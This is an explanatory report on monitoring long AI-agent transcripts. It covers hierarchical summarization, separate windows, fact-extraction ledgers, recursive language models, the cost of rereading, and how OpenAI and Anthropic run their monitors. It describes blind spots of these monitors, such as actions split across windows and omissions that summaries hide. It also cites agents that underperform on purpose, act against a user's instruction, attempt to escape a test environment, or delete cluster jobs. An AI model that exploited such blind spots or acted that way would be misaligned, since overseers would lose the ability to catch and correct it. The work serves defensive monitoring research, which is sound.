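This method dates from a time when context windows were tiny. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models to summarize novels that averaged more than 100,000 words, although the models could take in only 2,048 tokens, or about five pages. The procedure had three steps:

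1. Software cuts the book into short passages, and the model shrinks each to between a fifth and a tenth of its length.
2. The model joins the summaries of neighboring passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and summarizes the result.
3. It repeats this until one summary of the whole book remains.

Each prompt also included as many summaries of earlier passages as would fit, so that the model knew something of the story so far.

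Books were summarized in layers so that people could oversee the work. A person could rate any step by comparing a summary with the text it came from, without reading the whole book. Having people read whole books would have made each rating or sample summary more than 50 times as expensive. A person who doubted a statement in the final summary could also trace it back through the layers to the original passage.

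The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 a little over 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries from any individual step, because they contained errors from every layer. A person rating a summary at an upper layer couldn't catch an omission made at a lower one, because they saw only the summaries the model had worked from.

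Another test by Wu and colleagues gives some idea of how much a layer of summarizing can lose. A second model answered questions about books and films from the summaries alone. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, it scored 21.0 when it read the next-to-last layer of summaries and 18.5 when it read the final summary.

Dividing the text caused some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build through small details, such as growing resentment, where no single detail is important enough to include in a chapter summary. An agent that asks for slightly more access every few hours would produce the same kind of gradual pattern, which summaries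 could miss.

Anthropic adapted the method to monitoring when it let Claude operate computers by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the system. A model summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened. Hundreds of these summaries, usually all from the same user, then fit into one prompt, and a model writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites particular interactions so a reviewer can check the originals.

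Summarizing many interactions together finds problems that a monitor reading one at a time would miss. Clicking a button on a website might be a test of the site or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern over many interactions shows which. Summaries can also reveal problems that nobody named in advance. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned them.

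Staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred. These results are good, but the published figures don't separate harmful interactions from harmless ones, and ordinary sessions are easy to summarize correctly. If 98% of summaries are complete enough, a report based on 300 would include about six that aren't.

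The human review was better at catching false alarms than misses, because reviewers read the original text only after a report had suggested harmful use. If a summary had made harmful use look ordinary, nobody would have had a reason to open the original. To find such cases, an operator has to check a random sample of the reports that look harmless.

Compressing a transcript this much also leaves much of the judgment to the summarizer. A 400-token summary has only one token for each of the example's 400 actions, so it must omit nearly all of them. It will mention the deletion of "old_results" only if the summarizer already suspects that the deletion matters.

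### Separate windows

An operator who doesn't want to lose any text can divide the transcript instead. Software cuts the 800,000 tokens into 20 windows of 40,000 tokens, each with 20 actions. A monitor reads each window with the same instructions, and the operator treats the whole transcript as suspicious if the monitor flags any window. Each window is short enough for the monitor to review well, and the 20 readings can run at the same time. GPT-4.1 mini caught underperforming agents this way that it had missed when reading the same transcripts whole.

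The monitor that reads the deletion will not see the user's warning, though, because the two are ten windows apart. If the user had instead asked for the deletion in the first window, a monitor reading the eleventh could just as easily flag an action that the user wanted.

Users normally write much less than tools return, so a cheap remedy is to put all of the user's messages at the top of every window. If they total 5,000 tokens, this adds 100,000 tokens over the 20 windows, or $1 at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens. This would solve the "old_results" case, but it wouldn't help if the restriction came from a policy file that the agent opened on the first day.

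Patterns spread over several windows are harder to detect. The 400 actions form 79,800 pairs, and only 3,800 of them, under 5%, fall within a single window. If an agent reads a password file and sends the password out at some random later point, the two actions will probably be in different windows. Overlapping the windows by half nearly doubles the amount of text to read but raises the share of pairs covered to only about 7%.

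An operator could have a monitor read every possible pair of windows together, so that every pair of actions appears in at least one reading. That takes 190 readings of 80,000 tokens and costs $152. For a harmful pattern with three widely separated parts, the monitor would have to read every set of three windows, which would cost about $1,368.

Dividing a transcript also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless transcript is split into 20 windows, each with an independent 2% chance of a false flag, the transcript has a 33% chance of drawing at least one. Reducing that to 2% requires a false positive rate of about 0.1% per window. The stricter threshold will lose some of the recall gained by reading shorter windows.

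### Extracting facts before judging them

Yang and colleagues tested a method that keeps the whole transcript in view but divides the work into two stages. They started with records of an agent that reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. They then built four kinds of check, each with a harmful and a harmless version:

| Check | What the monitor has to do | Harmful version |
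|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Compare the payee with the one the user named | The agent pays "jake.thompsom" instead of "jake.thompson" |
| Tracking | Work out who holds a role | A file links logistics to Jake, but the agent pays Olivia |
| Structuring | Connect scattered payments | Three payments of $3,100 replace one prohibited payment of $9,500 |
| Constraints | Apply a restriction | The user allows payments only for the resort, but the agent spends the dining money |

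The transcripts fell into six length ranges: up to 10,000 tokens, 10,000 to 20,000, 20,000 to 30,000, 30,000 to 40,000, 40,000 to 50,000, and more than 50,000. The experimenters lengthened them with extra searches of emails and files. They put the violation at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 transcripts for each combination of length and position. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, scored the transcripts for suspicion from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap,

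$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $\mu$ is an average score. A monitor that can't tell the two kinds apart has a gap of zero, whether it suspects everything or nothing.

With an ordinary prompt asking for any suspicious behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated the shorter transcripts reasonably well, but the gap shrank to almost nothing beyond 50,000 tokens. It shrank most on retrieval and structuring. On tracking and constraints the gap was small at every length, so length can't be the main reason for those failures. The prompt may partly explain them, because it included the instruction that "actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious", which comes close to covering spending money from the wrong category.

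The alternative is a ledger, a short structured record of the relevant facts:

1. A first model reads the whole transcript and fills in a form. For tracking, the form asks for the role the user named, the person who holds it according to the files, and the person whom the agent paid.
2. A second model reads only the completed form and gives the suspicion score.

This staged approach restored Sonnet 4.5's gap to more than 1.5 points beyond 50,000 tokens for most of the checks, and it helped all seven models on constraints. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to judge any structuring transcript of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. Models completed the task when the first stage gave them a neutral instruction to parse a log.

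However, the comparison changes both the number of stages and the instructions. Each check had its own form, which specified what the first model should look for, whereas the ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious. In Xu's privacy experiment, one sentence naming the relevant check raised accuracy sharply without any second stage. Much of the ledger's gain may likewise come from more specific instructions. To test this, an experimenter would have to give the tailored question to a single-stage monitor.

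The forms also separate facts from judgment less cleanly than the idea suggests. For retrieval, tracking and constraints, the form ends with a pass or fail verdict, which the second model is told to trust. Only the structuring form lists the payments without a verdict, and that was the check where the second model sometimes failed to see anything wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the neutral wording, which can remove the warning signs along with the provocation. Three payments to one person look harmless to a judge who doesn't know that the user had prohibited the total amount.

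Weak models gained little on the harder checks. Claude Haiku 3.5 still struggled with the ledger, which is expected because the first model has to read the entire transcript and find the right facts. For the same reason, the method doesn't help with a transcript that exceeds the context window unless the operator also divides the transcript.

A gap of 1.5 is also compatible with poor recall. Suppose every harmless transcript scores 1, while 37.5% of the harmful ones score 5 and the rest score 1. The gap is 1.5, but the monitor misses 62.5% of the harmful transcripts. A monitor that separates the two groups perfectly could produce the same gap, so an operator would need to know a monitor's recall at a fixed false positive rate before relying on it.

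Added material made up more than half of the longest transcripts for the other checks but only 6% of the longest structuring transcripts, which is hard to reconcile with original records that typically ran to 20,000 or 30,000 tokens. Even the longest range starts at only a sixteenth of the length of the 800,000-token example.

A ledger should work well when an operator can describe the relevant facts without knowing what the misconduct is. For example, the operator might require it to list every deletion, along with any earlier message from the user about the deleted item. The "old_results" warning would then appear beside the deletion command.

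### Compaction and searchable records

Agents have a similar problem with their own history, because after compaction an agent has only a summary of the earlier parts of its session. OpenAI says that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. The loss can build up when a model repeatedly compresses its own summary. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

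OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra two additional kinds of memory in Codex, its coding agent. Astra can keep notes across context windows, which preserves details without repeatedly compressing them into a single summary. It can also search earlier windows for a requirement or test result it didn't write down. OpenAI introduced this in September 2026 as an experimental feature that would soon become Astra's default.

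If compaction had dropped the warning about "old_results", the deletion would look reasonable to a monitor that receives only the agent's current window. The full record would show that the agent broke the user's instruction, but the monitor would also need the window to tell whether the agent ignored the warning or had lost it. Operators should therefore keep both the original text and the summary when an agent compacts its history.

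The most developed way for a model to search a long record comes from Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*. A recursive language model works as follows:

1. Software stores the long text as a variable in a programming environment. The model receives only its length, its first few words and instructions for reaching the rest.
2. The model writes code that searches the text, prints small samples or cuts it into pieces.
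3. The code can call another model on each piece, in a loop if necessary, and store the answers.
4. The main model sees short extracts of the results, writes more code if it needs to, and finally returns an answer.

The main model's context window therefore never has to hold the whole text. The table compares this method with three alternatives, all using GPT-5. Scores are percentages, and the coding agent is OpenCode with the text in a file.

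| Task | Input tokens | Model alone | Compaction | Coding agent | Recursive model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about a code repository | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Labeling entries and combining the labels | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Listing pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

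On the first two tasks, an ordinary coding agent with a file did slightly better than the recursive model. The large difference was on the pairs task, which is the most like noticing that two distant actions add up to a harmful one. Looping over the text allowed comparisons that GPT-5 could hardly make in one reading, even though 32,000 tokens fit easily in its window. GPT-5 may have struggled partly because it had to write out a long list of pairs, whereas a monitor needs to find only one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test monitoring, and the questions stated exactly what made a pair count.

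The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair because GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries, while the recursive model could call the stronger GPT-5-mini. A better summarizer might have kept more, but it would still have had to choose what to keep, and nearly every entry mattered on the pairs task.

Later results with GPT-5.2 show that performance depends heavily on how the model divides the work. On LongCoT-mini, which tests long chains of reasoning rather than long inputs, the recursive version solved 50.6% of problems and GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%. But recursion lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. As with the ledger, the model had to be given a good plan, in this case to beat GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. Hints on how to break the problems up achieved this and raised the overall score to 65.6%.

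More layers of calls don't reliably help either. GPT-5's score on pairs rose from 58.0% to 76.0% when calls could make further calls, up to three levels deep. But Qwen3-Coder's score on the labeling task fell from 48% to 32%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to programming errors that spread from one level to the next. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, long delays and much higher token use.

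On the research questions, the recursive model cost an average of $0.99 per question, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost $1.50 to $2.75. The recursive model saved money by leaving text unread. This is sensible when the question identifies what to find, but a monitor looking for something nobody has described may skip the part that matters. For example, after finding the deletion command, the monitor could search for "old_results" and find the user's warning, but the same search would miss the warning if the user had written "please don't touch last year's experiments".

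### What repeated reading costs

Monitors catch more planted actions when they check a transcript often, as Martin and Roger found, but the price depends heavily on how much they reread. In the example, an action occurs every 2,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads everything so far at each action takes in

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 400) = 160.4 \text{ million tokens.}$$

The table uses GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, without any discount for recently processed text. The last column adds OpenAI's surcharge for requests over 272,000 tokens. All figures exclude the monitor's instructions and answers.

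| Schedule | Tokens read | Standard price | With surcharge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reading at the end | 800,000 | $8 | $16 |
| Everything so far, at each action | 160.4 million | $1,604 | $3,022 |
| Everything so far, at every twentieth action | 8.4 million | $84 | $160 |
| Twenty separate windows | 800,000 | $8 | $8 |

Checking at every twentieth action cuts the standard price by about 95%, but up to 19 more actions can follow a harmful one before the monitor checks. Separate windows have the same delay if a monitor reads each one as soon as it fills, so the only benefit of spending the extra $76 on rereading is that the monitor sees the earlier context.

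Notes can supply some of that context cheaply. If a monitor writes 500 tokens of notes after each window and passes all its notes so far to the next, the extra input costs about $0.95. Writing the notes costs another $0.50 at Astra's output price of $50 per million tokens. The total is about $9.45, compared with $84 for rereading. But the monitor has to recognize on first reading that a remark about "old_results" is worth writing down. If it doesn't, it could still find the remark later in a searchable copy of the earlier windows.

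### How OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents receives the whole conversation, including what the agent read, its reasoning and its tool calls. When OpenAI described the system in 2026, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI now uses a similar system when customers use Astra-class models. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorized.

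A monitor of this kind can compare a command with a much earlier instruction if it reads both reliably. A transcript longer than its context window must still be divided in some way, as many of those in the Hugging Face investigation had to be.

Anthropic divides transcript review between two monitors. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, the first reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. Anything it flags goes to the second, which also reads the prompt, containing the user's request and the earlier history. Both monitors were versions of Claude Opus 4.6 at the time. By August the second was Opus 4.8, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's next report.

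The completion-only monitor has a short input and can detect an agent that writes down a bad intention, but it can't check what the user allowed. It would catch the deletion of "old_results" only if the agent mentioned the warning in its reasoning, or if the deletion looked suspicious even without the warning. The second monitor's input includes the missing context but is long as a result.

Anthropic's own tests show how much that length can reduce detection. When it reasoned before giving a verdict, the second monitor flagged 87% of a set of hard MonitorBench cases. That fell to 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless text added before each case, and to 32% with another 200,000 added after it. The set had only 20 cases, each run three times. Anthropic considers the last condition less like real use because its monitor runs many times during a transcript, so it often reads an action soon after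 it happens.

Flags from both monitors then go through a second stage that removes common kinds of false alarm and uses hierarchical summaries to bring the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 transcripts a week. This stage filters out 95% of the flags from the monitor that sees the prompt. That makes the work manageable, but it can also discard correct flags. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both exchanges, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on a few high-risk kinds of behavior.

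Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026). The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Neither company has published enough for outsiders to tell which arrangement works better. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how often the later filters pass those attacks on to a person. (The April report includes only a very small test of the second stage.) OpenAI says its monitor flags everything employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

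GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of artificial attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers then escalate. The share of attacks caught by the whole system could be much lower than the share flagged by the first monitor. For example, if the monitor flags 90% of attacks, 80% of those reach a reviewer after summarization, and the reviewer recognizes 90% of the attacks they see, the system catches about 65%.
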